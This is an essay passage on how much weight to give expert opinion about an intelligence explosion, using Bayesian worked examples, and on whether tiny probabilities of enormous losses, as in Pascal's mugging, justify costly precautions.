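Suppose a reader raised her estimate of the probability of an intelligence explosion because Bostrom thought one plausible, and then read that his model had treated research effort as roughly constant when it had grown enormously. She should reverse most of that increase, since she now knows what his opinion was based on. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* describes a similar case on a larger scale. In the early 2000s, the arguments for a very fast take-off had significant gaps, and several people became much more sympathetic to a slow take-off after others published the case for it. Anyone who had adopted the confident opinions of the time would have been surer than the arguments justified.

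An argument never quite screens off the opinion of the person making it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that an expert is more likely to have heard of any evidence on the other side, and that judging a step in an argument may take decades of experience. People also publish only part of what convinced them. A laboratory head who has watched an unreleased system do research may not be able to describe it, so an outsider who has read everything he has written can still learn something from his opinion.

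The same problem arises with a person's own conclusions. A woman who reads the arguments and decides that an intelligence explosion is unlikely can't count both the arguments and the fact that a sensible person, herself, found them weak. On one view, her judgement replaces the arguments, so if an equally sensible friend disagrees, the two judgements cancel out and she should suspend belief. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, argues that the equal-weight view of disagreement depends on this replacement principle and that the principle is false. If he is right, she may still use a flaw she has found in an argument as evidence after hearing that capable people don't think it is a flaw.

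### When a reader can't judge the reasons

All of this assumes the reader can tell a good argument from a bad one. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. Velikovsky's account seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks, whose theories were equally convincing but contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and should leave it to the archaeologists.

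A convincing argument on that subject has a likelihood ratio of 1 for Alexander, because false arguments convince him as often as true ones. A specialist might find 80% of true arguments convincing but only 20% of false ones, which gives a ratio of 4. An essay that convinces both of them is therefore evidence only for the specialist. For a reader like Alexander, argument doesn't screen off authority, so the experts' opinion keeps its full weight even after he has read the essay.

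Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, thinks most people are in this position on most expert subjects. Expertise is so narrow that even someone trained in a neighbouring field may misjudge the evidence. He recommends "shallow research", which means reading mainstream sources to find out whom to trust rather than to settle the question oneself. His case is strongest on subjects with a large body of expert knowledge, such as vaccine safety. There is no such body of knowledge about a singularity, and a reader who looks for the consensus will find a survey of people who mostly haven't thought about it much. Parts of the question do have experts, though. A reader who can't assess the economics of research can still ask economists, and can keep her prior unchanged when she reads a brilliant essay she has no way to check.

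### What new evidence does to old opinions

Direct evidence from AI systems can screen off opinions, just as an argument can. Suppose an intelligence explosion has a 40% chance if the returns to AI research diminish slowly, and a 1% chance if they diminish quickly. A reader who thinks there is a 20% chance that they diminish slowly puts the chance of an explosion at 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 1%, or about 9%. She then learns that most experts think the returns diminish slowly, and treats this as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. This raises her probability that they diminish slowly from 20% to 33%, and her estimate of an explosion from about 9% to 14%.

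Now suppose someone measures the returns directly and gets a result that is ten times as probable if they diminish slowly as if they don't. Her estimate would be 28.9% from the measurement alone, and it is 33.5% with the experts' opinion included. The opinion raised her estimate by more than half before the measurement, but raises it by only about a sixth afterwards. If the measurement had made it certain that the returns diminish slowly, her estimate would have been 40% whatever the experts thought.

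Nobody has made a measurement that good, and METR's estimate that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at one company is only a start. There is much more evidence on Nielsen's first step. A mathematician working with an AI has now produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so opinions from 2010 about whether machines could contribute to work at that level are worth very little, whichever side they took. Using a 0.9 chance of human-level AI within a century at both ends of his moderate range changes the overall probability from about 1–50% to 5–58%, which raises the low end more than fourfold but barely moves the high end. Most of the remaining disagreement is about self-improvement and what would follow, where older opinions keep more of their weight because there is less new evidence to replace them.

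### Belief, study and precaution

The reader in the worked example, who gives a singularity an 11% chance, may still think people should study it. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson expected the event to be very distant but found nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the subject. *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) adds that the subject is worth studying because the arguments raise interesting questions about minds and machines, whether or not the event occurs.

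Precautions cost more than study, so they need a higher probability. Ignoring any doubt about whether it would work, a precaution is worth taking when

probability of the loss × size of the loss > cost of the precaution.

Spending $1 million to prevent a $1 billion disaster makes sense if the disaster's probability is above 0.1%, but spending $200 million makes sense only if it is above 20%. One of Nielsen's readers took his 1% to 50% probability of a singularity, guessed that a singularity would have a 1% to 50% chance of destroying most life on Earth, and multiplied the two to get a 0.01% to 25% probability of that disaster. Either precaution would make sense at the top of that range, but neither would at the bottom. The reader thought the estimate was enough reason to stop rushing towards a singularity, but the range is too wide to show how much anyone should give up to avoid one.

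The formula also has a well-known weakness. Under it, a big enough loss justifies the precaution however small the probability. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet anyway and promises to repay him with an enormous number of happy days of life. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But he values every extra happy day as much as the last, so the mugger can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Critics say that people who worry about a singularity are in Pascal's position.

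A rule that avoids this is hard to find. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a person on her deathbed whom God offers a ticket for more life. She can repeatedly swap her ticket for one that gives ten times as many years but is 0.1% less likely to work. Each swap looks sensible, but after 10,000 of them her chance of getting anything is about one in 22,000. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has at least one of three consequences. She should keep swapping, which is reckless; or she should at some point refuse a vastly better prize because of a tiny extra risk, which is timid; or A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

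In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel concludes from this that such formulas are tools that fail when the values are huge, and that people can reasonably do without them then, as they did for most of history. On this view, Pascal can refuse to hand over his wallet, but it leaves open how small a probability has to be before the formulas fail.

An 11% chance is not that small, and people buy insurance against much less likely events. The objection is stronger against claims about what one person's action would achieve. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint of beer and relies on the minute chance that an everyday act could affect the whole future of humanity. A donor who thinks a singularity is 11% likely may have only a one-in-a-billion chance of changing how it goes. *Pascal's mugging*, an article on the Effective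 Altruism Forum, replies that few people think it foolish to vote, even though a single vote almost never decides an election. The comparison is fair for a one-in-a-billion chance, but not for chances too small for anyone to estimate.

With such tiny chances, anyone can also claim vast stakes for the opposite policy. Someone might say that banning advanced AI has a tiny chance of saving trillions of future people, and someone else that the ban has a tiny chance of losing as many, because it would block a machine that would have stopped a deadly plague. If neither can say which chance is larger, the trillions are no reason to prefer either policy.
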